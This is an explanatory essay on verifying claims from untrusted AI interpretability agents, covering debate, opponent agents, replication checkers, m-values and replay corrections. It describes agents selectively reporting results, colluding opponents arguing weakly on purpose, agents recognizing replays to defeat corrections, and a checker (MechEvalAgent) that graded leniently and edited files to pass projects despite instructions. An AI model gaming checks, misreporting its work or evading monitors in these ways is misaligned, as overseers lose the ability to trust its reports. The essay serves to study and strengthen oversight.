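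A real Morgana will not find every misleading part. A further theorem allows for this with a number α, which compares how often Morgana and Merlin succeed in convincing Arthur on images where a suitable part exists. With two classes of equal size,

precision ≥ 1 − c − (κ/α) × s ÷ [1 − c + (κ/α) × s]

Here *precision* is the average chance that an image containing Merlin's part has the class he used it to indicate. The error rate c is how often Arthur fails with Merlin's help, and s is how often Morgana fools him, each measured on the class where it is higher. In the fish example, the formula guarantees a precision of only 36%, while the actual precision is 50%. The table shows the precision the formula guarantees if c and s are both 5% and κ is 1.

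| Morgana's success relative to Merlin's (α) | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|
| Equal | 90% |
| One tenth | 61% |
| One hundredth | 11% |

Arthur's error rates are the same in every row. If an opponent rarely fools the judge, the evidence may be good or the opponent may be weak. Wäldchen and colleagues say that an auditor who relies on this method needs a Morgana with as much computing power as the Merlin under audit. They also cannot yet confirm that a real dataset has a small κ, although on handwritten digits their guarantee never exceeded the measured precision.

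In another test, they trained a classifier on census data to accept only men, and penalized Merlin for revealing a person's sex. When Arthur did not have to resist Morgana, Merlin communicated sex indirectly, by sending education for men and working hours for women. When Arthur had to withstand Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to showing the person's sex. A heavier penalty stopped this, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the classifier could no longer discriminate. Wäldchen and colleagues had already removed marital status and family relationship from the data. Both are closely linked to sex, and Merlin could use them instead when they were available. The method can expose an arbitrary code but can't distinguish a cause from something that usually accompanies it.

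Ordinary debate does not provide this guarantee, because the judge sees both players' evidence together. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset in which no single part of an image gives any information about its class, yet a judge who sees a part from each player can always identify the class. If the judge has to assess each part separately, the best strategy fails a third of the time. A verifier could likewise check whether each experiment supports the claim by itself, in addition to judging who won the debate.

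### Human judges with one adviser or two

People do not adjust to a hostile selector as thoroughly as a trained network can, so the benefit of an opponent has to be measured with human judges too. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half skeptics, to judge claims about the disease. GPT-4o played the advisers and cited evidence from sources the researchers supplied. The judges gave an initial answer, questioned either two opposing advisers (debate) or one adviser (consultancy) over three rounds, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

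The average for consultancy combines two large and opposite effects, which appear when the published results are regrouped by whether the consultant was right:

| Consultant's position | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 230 | 61% | 37% |

The judges mostly followed the consultant. The last row applies to a verifier facing an agent that wants to mislead, because such an agent will not argue for the truth as often as half of the time.

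Judges with mainstream views also switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often in debates (8.6%) than in consultancies (22.9%). Among skeptics, final accuracy was only 4.7 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, and this difference could be due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with less familiar topics. Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development. In one pair, the United States either restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and gave up. Claude Opus 4.5 played the advisers.

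| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 58.2 → 67.9 | 57.4 → 73.4 |

Under consultancy, judges heard from a single adviser and became 16 points more confident in answers that were no better than before. That rise could not be chance, though the small fall in their accuracy easily could be. The debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve, which may explain part of its gain.

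Selective reporting probably explains some of the failures of consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments with human consultants, judges made many of their mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

A simpler arrangement would have one agent argue both sides. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) tested this with 192 people, who answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They could consult GPT-3.5, which was right on 75% of the questions, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. This group was right 73% of the time and the others 69%, which was not a significant difference overall. Neither group did better than the model alone, but people who had read both sides were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. In a second study, participants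 grew more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

GPT-3.5 had no stake in the outcome, but an untrusted interpretability agent may have one. If it had to argue against its own claim, it could choose weak counterarguments and leave out the strong ones, so the opponent should be a separate agent.

### Debates that exploit the judge's biases

Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They worried that this might not hold with human judges, because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that style can also sway a judge. In their experiment, 369 people each read one debate about a detective story. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, and both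 were instructed to use only facts from the story. Each began by presenting the facts that favored its side, so both were selecting true evidence.

In most of the debates, Liu and colleagues had one side's arguments rewritten to exploit a weakness in human judgment. Some versions were longer or full of jargon, some contained logical fallacies, and some relied on information the reader had seen early on. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The estimated effects of the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant by itself. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges toward the intended side, so an average attempt at manipulation might have a smaller effect.

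Only 30% of the participants could tell which side was using such a technique. Of those who could, 48% favored that side, compared with 63% of the rest.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because the same side always spoke first in each story and there were only four stories. In the pixel game, the player who moved second had the advantage. The two figures average 52%, which is little better than guessing. The task was hard, since Liu and colleagues had picked the innocent suspect whom earlier readers found most suspicious. But the result shows that a judge can hear true facts from both sides and still be unable to tell which side is right.

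People who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive. Better judges may have paid more attention to physical evidence, so telling everyone to do so might not help. For an interpretability claim, the closest equivalent to physical evidence is the result of an experiment that the verifier has rerun. A verifier could limit the influence of style by having both agents submit short entries in a fixed format that covers the claim, prompts, intervention and outcome, and by not allowing closing speeches.

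### When an AI judge benefits from an opponent

A developer with thousands of reports to check would probably want an AI judge, and the evidence that debates help AI judges is mixed. In the study by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before reading the debates and 79% afterwards, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. None of three small open models improved significantly, and one, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72% to 48%.

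The researchers also put a false belief about the topic in some AI judges' instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 13% of the questions correctly before the debates and 8% after them, so reading the truth alongside the falsehood did not correct it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% but still answered most questions incorrectly.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. Their AI judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training. A verifier of interpretability claims is better placed to benefit from debate, because it can't know beforehand what an ablation on an untested prompt will do.

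Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when an opponent helps. One model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, a critic that was free to agree said whether the answer was right, and a weaker model judged. The table compares the judge's performance with and without the critic, using F1, which here gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

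| Critic and judge | Task | Change in F1, in points | Judge checked for itself, with a critic present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 91–100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 97–98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (could be chance) | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 25–53% |

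In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less with a critic than alone and tended to summarize what the critic had said. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't tell whether the improvement depended on the critic's advantage, the judge's checking, or the models' general ability. The gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

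Most of the benefit came from a single critique. Judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. On the code tasks, adding a second adviser who also argued for the proposed answer did not provide the same benefit, so extra computing power alone does not explain it. A verifier might therefore need only one round from an opponent, which would also limit the opportunity for rhetoric.

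Very weak judges may do better with a less combative format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. This did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judges, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger groups. Cooperation would be risky with an untrusted interpretability agent, though, because the two agents could agree on a version of the facts that suits them both.

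### What the opponent needs in interpretability

None of these experiments involved the internals of a neural network, so the rest of this section applies their results to interpretability. Suppose a verifier brings in an opponent to challenge the agent in the 200-prompt example.

The opponent needs the same access to the target model that the agent had. If it can only read the report, it sees the same 20 successes as the verifier and can do little more than criticize the wording. With access, it can ablate the head on requests about fraud and show that the refusals remain. If it earns a reward for finding a rival explanation, it can also search for a second circuit that the agent did not report.

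Access to the agent's run log would let the agent and its opponent settle a dispute over a total with very little checking. Irving and colleagues describe the method for counting prime numbers, and it also works for prompts. Suppose the agent claims that ablation removed the refusal on 190 of 200 listed prompts, when the true number is 60. The opponent asks how many of the 190 were in each half of the list. At least one of the two answers must be too high, so the opponent picks that half and asks again. After at most eight rounds, they disagree about a single prompt, and the verifier runs it. The method requires a fixed list of prompts, a target model that gives the same output each time, and an opponent that has run the whole list and so knows which half to pick.

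Equal computing power matters because, as Wäldchen and colleagues argue, an opponent's failure to find counterevidence means little if it could not have found any. An opponent that can run only 100 random tests will usually miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand requests. Even equal computing power may not be enough if the agent already knows where its claim fails, as a copy of the target model might. The verifier can measure the opponent's strength by mixing in claims with known flaws and counting how many the opponent detects. These claims should be unpublished, or the opponent may remember the answers.

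The opponent's reward must be designed carefully, because an opponent can select its evidence too. If a head controls refusal on 95% of requests, 200 tests will produce about ten failures. An opponent rewarded for every failure would present all ten, and next to the agent's 20 successes, the head would appear to control refusal only two-thirds of the time. The verifier can avoid this by treating the opponent's evidence as a suggestion about where to look. If the opponent says that the claim fails on fraud requests, the verifier tests this on its own random sample, as it would any pattern found by a search. The opponent gets its reward if the failure shows up there and is large enough to contradict the frozen claim. It should also be able to get some reward for correctly agreeing with a sound claim, or it will have a reason to object to everything. If the evidence from both sides doesn't settle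 whether the claim is true, the verifier should be able to answer "don't know" and treat the claim as unproven.

Finally, the opponent must not share the agent's interest in the outcome. The pixel game was zero-sum, and neither player had any other goal. If an interpretability agent is protecting a hidden goal in the target model, a copy of that model would be a poor opponent because it may have the same goal. It could attack the report on a minor point, lose, and leave the verifier more confident than it would have been without a debate. A reward for winning doesn't prevent this if the opponent values the hidden goal more than the reward. A model from another developer is less likely to have the same goal, although it may still make some of the same mistakes. Testing the opponent on claims with planted flaws offers only limited protection, because a colluding opponent could expose all of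 those flaws and then deliberately argue weakly against the one report that matters to it.

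## Independent agents that repeat the investigation

A verifier can have other agents repeat the investigation and compare their results with the original, instead of rewarding an opponent for attacking the report. How much selection this reveals depends on how many of the first agent's choices the other agents reuse.

### Rerunning, varying and starting again

An exact rerun keeps every choice the first agent made. A rerun on new inputs or another model keeps the claim and the method but changes the cases. In an *independent reinvestigation*, the second agent gets only the question and makes all the choices itself. Applied to the 200-prompt example, they would work like this:

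| Repetition | What the second agent gets | Selection it can reveal | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | The code and the 20 prompts | None | 20 successes out of 20 |
| Rerun on new inputs | The code and the claim | Favorable prompts | About 6 successes out of 20 |
| Rerun on another model | The code and the claim | A model chosen because the claim fits it | Unclear, since another model may refuse by other means |
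| Independent reinvestigation | The question of what makes the model refuse | Favorable prompts, components, ablations or metrics, and rival explanations left out | Possibly a different head or circuit |

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, a reviewer agent reran the first drafts of five AI-written papers and reproduced the reported numbers every time. But one abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. The reviewer objected to this as a problem of interpretation, since the rerun had matched the reported numbers. The writing agent then added the missing conditions.

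The closest thing to an independent reinvestigation in interpretability is an experiment in *Mechanist* (2026). It gave three AI systems only the claim from each of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the paper or its code, and had them design and run their own tests. The paper's own system, also called Mechanist, scored 92.2% for executing experiments and 86.5% for analyzing results, ahead of Claude Code and the AI Scientist. These scores rate the quality of the work and don't show how many of the claims held up. The systems were also told which claim to test, so they did not make the important choice of what to investigate. In the 200-prompt example, a verifier would do better to ask what controls refusal without naming the head.

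If a second agent fails to get the same result, it may have made a mistake itself. *RECLAIM* (2026) had four agents try to reproduce the central claims of machine learning papers. The best reproduction rate was 41% when the papers' authors had released code, data and model weights, and 15% when the agent had to rebuild the method from the paper. The agents left most of their computing budget unused. The two strongest agents were less likely than the two weakest to rebuild a method without checking it against the paper, but just as likely to measure the wrong released file or model.

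### What MechEvalAgent can catch

Bai and colleagues' automated checker, MechEvalAgent, tries to replicate a project's results and also runs tests on new cases. AI agents carried out 20 of the 30 projects it checked. Ten of those 20 tried to replicate a published finding, and the other ten studied an open question, such as how a model recognizes sarcasm.

MechEvalAgent runs three kinds of check:

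- *Coherence* checks cover whether the conclusions match the results, whether the code follows the plan, and whether the agent did what its instructions asked.
- *Reproducibility* checks cover whether the code runs correctly and whether a second agent gets the same results.
- *Generalizability* checks cover whether a finding holds on a new model or new data, and whether a new method works on a similar task.

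Three of the study's authors filled in the same checklists by hand, one author per project. MechEvalAgent agreed with them on more than 80% of judgments and found 67 of the 87 failures they had found. It also reported 51 failures that they had overlooked, mostly in reproducibility and generalizability, which take people the longest to check. The three authors took an average of 2.2 hours per project. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for a project done by an agent and about an hour for one done by a human.

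Bai and colleagues ran MechEvalAgent three times on each project and counted an item as failed if it failed in any run. This strict rule makes it easier to find extra problems. When they required two failures out of three, agreement with the experts rose to 89.4%.

Most of the failures involved broken code, missing statistics or weak justification, so these figures do not measure how well MechEvalAgent detects selective reporting. Four of its checks could do so in some cases:

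| Check | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The code follows the plan | An agent that replaced its planned method with one that gave a better result | An agent that wrote the plan to suit the result |
| The report justifies each choice | An unexplained choice, such as the size of a circuit | A favorable choice with a plausible reason |
| A second agent gets the same results without seeing the report | Selection that departs from the plan | Selection written into the plan or the code |
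| The finding holds on new data | A claim that rarely holds elsewhere | A claim that holds on some new cases |

The replication check exposed the agent that had scored its circuit on only 20 examples. The replicator worked from the plan and a description of the code, and the instructions specified the full dataset. If the plan had specified those 20 examples, the replicator would probably have used them too.

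The check on new data is too lenient to reliably catch the agent in the 200-prompt example. A finding passes if it holds on one new example, and the checker has up to three tries to find one. If each try is a random prompt and the head matters on 30% of prompts, the claim that it matters passes with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A verifier who required 15 successes on 20 random prompts would almost never pass it.

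Bai and colleagues also found that MechEvalAgent graded leniently, exploiting ambiguities in the checklist to pass projects. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions nearly stopped the edits, but an untrusted agent could still write its report to exploit the leniency.

### Agreement with published explanations

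Before relying on a replicating agent, a verifier might test whether it can rediscover circuits that human researchers have already explained. Haklay and colleagues found several problems with this test. They had their agent explain the components of six published circuits, and used GPT-5 to match its explanations with the published ones. They then gave the agent's underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, a fixed batch of results and had it write explanations without running any experiments. It did about as well as the agent, so a high score doesn't show that an agent can design good experiments, which a replicator needs to do.

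An agent can also match the published answer from memory or by guessing. Claude remembered the circuit for the Mary sentence, and so did GPT-5, which judged the answers. For a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, Claude guessed an algorithm much like the published one without seeing any results.

Claude's work gave little sign that it remembered the published analysis. It never mentioned recognizing the Mary task, mostly avoided the published terminology, and still got some components wrong. Haklay and colleagues also blended scrambled results into the experimental results Claude saw, and its accuracy collapsed only when the scrambled share exceeded 70%. Below that level, Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or recognized the real pattern through the noise. If two replicators remember the same paper, their agreement may add nothing to what the paper already showed.

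The published explanation can also be wrong. The label "previous-token head" fits a head in Pythia-160M on only 42% of inputs, but an agent that denied that the head attends to the previous token would lose marks. In the box task, the published description also did not consistently fit several heads.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer, so it works on circuits nobody has explained before. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good grouping puts together heads that can be swapped with little effect. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's groupings between −0.13 and 0.07 on average. The test only checks which heads belong together, so the agent could group them correctly and still describe their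 job wrongly.

### The m-value

Even fair reinvestigations give different results, so the verifier needs a way to judge whether a reported result is unusual. Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value*, short for multiverse value. It is the probability that a defensible analysis of the same data, drawn from a stated collection of analyses, would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one:

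m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share with a result at or above it)

The doubling allows for extreme results in either direction. The m-value measures how unusual a result is among different analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value measures how unusual it would be if the same analysis were run on different data. If someone reported an analysis drawn at random from the collection, m would be below 0.05 about 5% of the time.

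Miao and colleagues build the collection with a procedure they call *Agentic Bootstrap*:

1. A language model writes several personas for the agents, some with opposing beliefs and one neutral.
2. Several agents with each persona analyze the data, and a log keeps every analysis they try, including those they would not have reported.
3. Other agents repair or remove analyses with serious errors.
4. The verifier compares the reported result with those that remain.

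On the question of immigration and support for the welfare state, 60 agents produced about 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed review. The whole collection cost about $100 and can be reused for every report on the same question. Of these analyses, 71% gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of z-statistics ranged from −5.3 to 2.9, which includes strongly significant negative results and significant positive ones. The middle 95% of effect sizes covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the limited number of respondents did.

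They then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human research teams. If the teams had reported random draws from the collection, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. The actual shares were 13.5% and 1.8%. Among the statistically significant human analyses, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant analyses. Miao and colleagues read this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. Some of the difference could come from methods the agents never tried, since about 20% of the human analyses used a type of statistical model missing from the agents' collection.

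A small interpretability case shows the calculation. Suppose an agent reports that ablating one head removes 85% of refusals. The verifier has 200 other agents investigate the head independently, and each chooses its own prompts and ablation method and contributes one result. Most of them find that ablation removes between 20% and 45% of refusals, but three get 85% or more. The share on that side is 3/200, or 0.015, so

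m = 2 × 0.015 = 0.03

The reported figure is unusual enough to need an explanation, but the estimate is rough because only three results fall in the tail. Its standard error is 2 × √(0.015 × 0.985 / 200), or about 0.017, and the true m-value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.006 to 0.09. If each agent contributed many analyses, the estimate would be even less precise, because analyses by the same agent tend to resemble one another.

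An agent that knows roughly what the others will find can also choose a result just inside the limit. In the immigration data, any result with a z-statistic between −5.3 and 2.9 has an m-value above 0.05. An agent could therefore report a significant effect in either direction without looking unusual. The m-value only rules out the most extreme choices, so the verifier should look at the whole distribution. In the small case, the middle of the distribution is more informative about the head than the reported 85%.

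The m-value also depends on who contributes to the collection. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding a persona with extreme views can make an extreme result look ordinary, even if the report and the data stay the same.

### Replaying the agent on different data

Gunsilius and colleagues use a different method that keeps the same agent and instructions but changes the data. If the agent chooses an analysis more often when the result looks good, its p-value is too low. They correct it as follows:

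1. The agent analyzes the full dataset and reports one analysis with a p-value, p.
2. Software draws many random subsets of the data and runs the reported analysis on each. It sorts the subsets into favorable ones, where the p-value is at most p, and unfavorable ones, where it is higher.
3. A fresh copy of the agent gets each subset with the original instructions and chooses an analysis.
4. The researchers count how often the copies choose the original analysis in each group.

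The *selection multiplier*, λ, is the chance that the agent chooses the analysis when its result is favorable, divided by the overall chance that it chooses it. The corrected p-value is λ × p. If a is the rate of choosing the analysis on favorable subsets and b is the rate on unfavorable ones, this gives

corrected p = (p × a) ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

When GPT-6-Luna wrote for the imaginary pro-immigration think tank, its original p-value was 0.0123, and its 1,000 reruns gave a = 0.158 and b = 0.064. The multiplier is about 2.4 and the corrected p-value is about 0.030, so the result is weaker than Luna reported but still significant.

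The correction was much larger on the simulated employment program, which had no effect on anything. Where the researchers could calculate a multiplier, its median was 19. The share of datasets with a significant result fell from 98% to 5.1%, close to the 5% that a valid test should give. This took 640 replays per report. The replay method also misses some real effects. In one simulation, it detected the effect 49% of the time with 240 replays, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance.

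The replay correction and the m-value detect different problems. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value of 0.23 for Luna's immigration result, so it looked ordinary among 811 analyses by similar agents, but the replays showed that Luna had chosen it partly for its p-value. Conversely, an agent that knows from the start that the head it is studying matters for weapons requests would choose that topic in every replay, whatever the results, so its multiplier would be 1. Its result could still have a low m-value because other agents would test other topics.

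The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's selection behavior must be stable. Its choice can't depend more strongly on the results with the full dataset than with the smaller subsets.
- The agent must choose the same analysis reasonably often. With an instruction such as "find me something interesting", it may never do so. For 19 of 99 simulated reports, no replay matched the original analysis.
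- The agent must describe its analysis truthfully and judge correctly whether a replay matches. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "Trust your agent".

A verifier can't make the last assumption about an untrusted agent, so a separate model would have to compare the code from each run. In the restaurant study, a stronger model checked the matches, but it compared the agents' own descriptions rather than their code.

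An agent that recognizes a replay could also defeat the correction. Suppose it originally chose an analysis only because the p-value was 0.01. If it chooses that analysis in every replay, whether or not the result is favorable, its choice will appear not to depend on the result, so a and b will be equal, the multiplier will be 1, and the p-value will stay at 0.01.

In early trials, some agents noticed that the sample size in the data description did not match the file, and they spent time trying to reconcile the two. Gunsilius and colleagues then corrected the description for every subset and prevented the agents from seeing one another's work. An untrusted agent might still become suspicious if its dataset is much smaller than usual for the task.

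### Adapting these methods to a neural network

Both groups developed their methods for datasets such as surveys and trials, where chance determines who is included. A trained network's weights are frozen, so ablating the same head on the same prompt normally gives the same result. To use either method, a verifier has to decide what varies.

For the m-value, the network takes the place of the fixed dataset, and the prompts, components, ablation methods and metrics vary. Miao and colleagues suggest that their approach also applies when researchers can choose between benchmarks, software or metrics. But the results must be on the same scale. If one agent reports a change in logits and another a change in accuracy, the verifier can't tell which result is more extreme. In a study of refusal, every agent could report the share of refusals its intervention removes on the same kind of request.

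The claim also has to be narrow enough that the verifier can compare the agents' results. If the agents are asked only what controls refusal, many will name different heads. The verifier could first let some agents search freely for rival explanations, then have other agents estimate the effect of the head named in the claim.

The verifier has to supply prompts to resample for the replays. If an agent writes its own prompts, it could submit the program that generates them, and the verifier would run that program again for each replay. Prompts written from the same template should stay together in resampling, as Gunsilius and colleagues kept all respondents from the same country together. The method also needs a p-value, and therefore a precise hypothesis to test, for example that ablating a particular head removes no more refusals than ablating a typical head.

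New prompts for an interpretability study usually cost much less than new survey respondents, so every replay could get a fresh set of prompts as large as the original. The agent then could not recognize a replay by its size, and the verifier would not have to assume that the agent behaves the same way with less data.

The corrected result would apply only to this network and this population of prompts. To make a claim about other networks, the verifier would have to repeat the work on them, for example on versions trained from different random starting weights. The replays would also miss selection that happened before the investigation began. If the agent remembers from a published paper which head to name, it will name that head in every replay.

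### When the unusual result is better

A result can be unusual because the agent did better work than the others. Suppose 197 of 200 agents ablate only one head and find almost no effect, because backup heads take over. The other three also ablate the backups and find a large effect. Their result is correct, even though its m-value is only 0.03.

The quality of agents' work also varies. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested ten agent configurations on 20 tasks that involved finding concepts in a model's activations. The agents came close to an expert baseline at telling concepts apart, but were well behind it at using what they found to steer the model. Running more experiments mattered less than testing hypotheses rigorously, choosing informative counterexamples and interpreting the results correctly. A large group of mediocre agents could therefore outvote a good one.

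If a result has a low m-value, the verifier should look for the analysis choice that distinguishes it from the other results. Miao and colleagues trained a program on the immigration data to predict from an analysis's choices whether its estimate would be positive. Given one analysis with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, the program ranked the first as more likely to be positive 92% of the time. In the backup example, a similar comparison would identify joint ablation as the distinguishing choice. The verifier could then judge whether joint ablation is the better method and test it on fresh prompts.

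### Replicators with the same blind spots

Agreement between replicators can be misleading too. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute consider a developer who relies on AI agents' research to decide whether a new model is safe. In one example, agents write ten papers, each with some evidence that the model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. The risk looks low if the papers are independent, but it is much higher if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, because they can then all be wrong together.

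Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such correlated errors. Agents may share weights, training data and training methods; human reviewers may share biases; and studies may share assumptions and techniques. They expect AI agents' work to be more correlated than human researchers'. Some connections are easy to find, such as two papers that use the same interpretability technique, but others may remain unknown. A group of papers can also depend on one another even if no two appear related.

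If ten replicators each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw in a report, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If there is also a 5% chance that the flaw falls in a blind spot they all share, the chance that all ten miss it rises to at least 5%. Adding another hundred replicators of the same kind would not bring it below 5%.

Using models from different developers may not be enough to make replicators independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Averaging the results of ten replicators with errors this strongly correlated would reduce random error only about as much as averaging 1.2 to 1.3 independent results.

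Forecasting probably exaggerates the problem, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly notes that two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than chance predicts, even if neither has influenced the other. Excess agreement therefore depends on what the researcher assumes independent models would do. But a verifier still has a problem if every replicator fails on the same difficult claim, whatever the reason.

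Stronger models may not solve this either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found on three datasets that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, and that this affects the use of one model to judge another. Miao and colleagues also got similar m-values for the human immigration studies when they rebuilt their collection with OpenAI's Codex instead of Claude Code. The two collections agreed on whether a result's m-value was below 0.05 in 93% of cases. This could mean that the m-value is robust, or that both systems overlook the same analyses.

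Bowkis and colleagues' argument concerns agents that are not deliberately sabotaging the research. If the agents are untrusted, shared interests add to the problem. MechEvalAgent's replicator is the same model as the original agent in a fresh session, so if the original had a reason to hide something, the replicator might have the same reason. The m-value would fail in the same way if 200 copies of an agent all avoided the prompts that would count against its claim, because a selective report would fall in the middle of their results and look typical.

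A verifier can reduce the overlap by using models from several developers and assigning them different methods. Some could ablate heads jointly while others patch activations, and each group could draw its prompts from a different source. The verifier can measure the remaining overlap with planted flaws, which can also test an opposing agent. If three replicators each miss 20% of the flaws independently, all three should miss the same flaw only 0.8% of the time. If all three miss the same flaw 15% of the time, the second and third replicators add little to the first. As with an opposing agent, a good score on planted flaws does not rule out a shared hidden interest.
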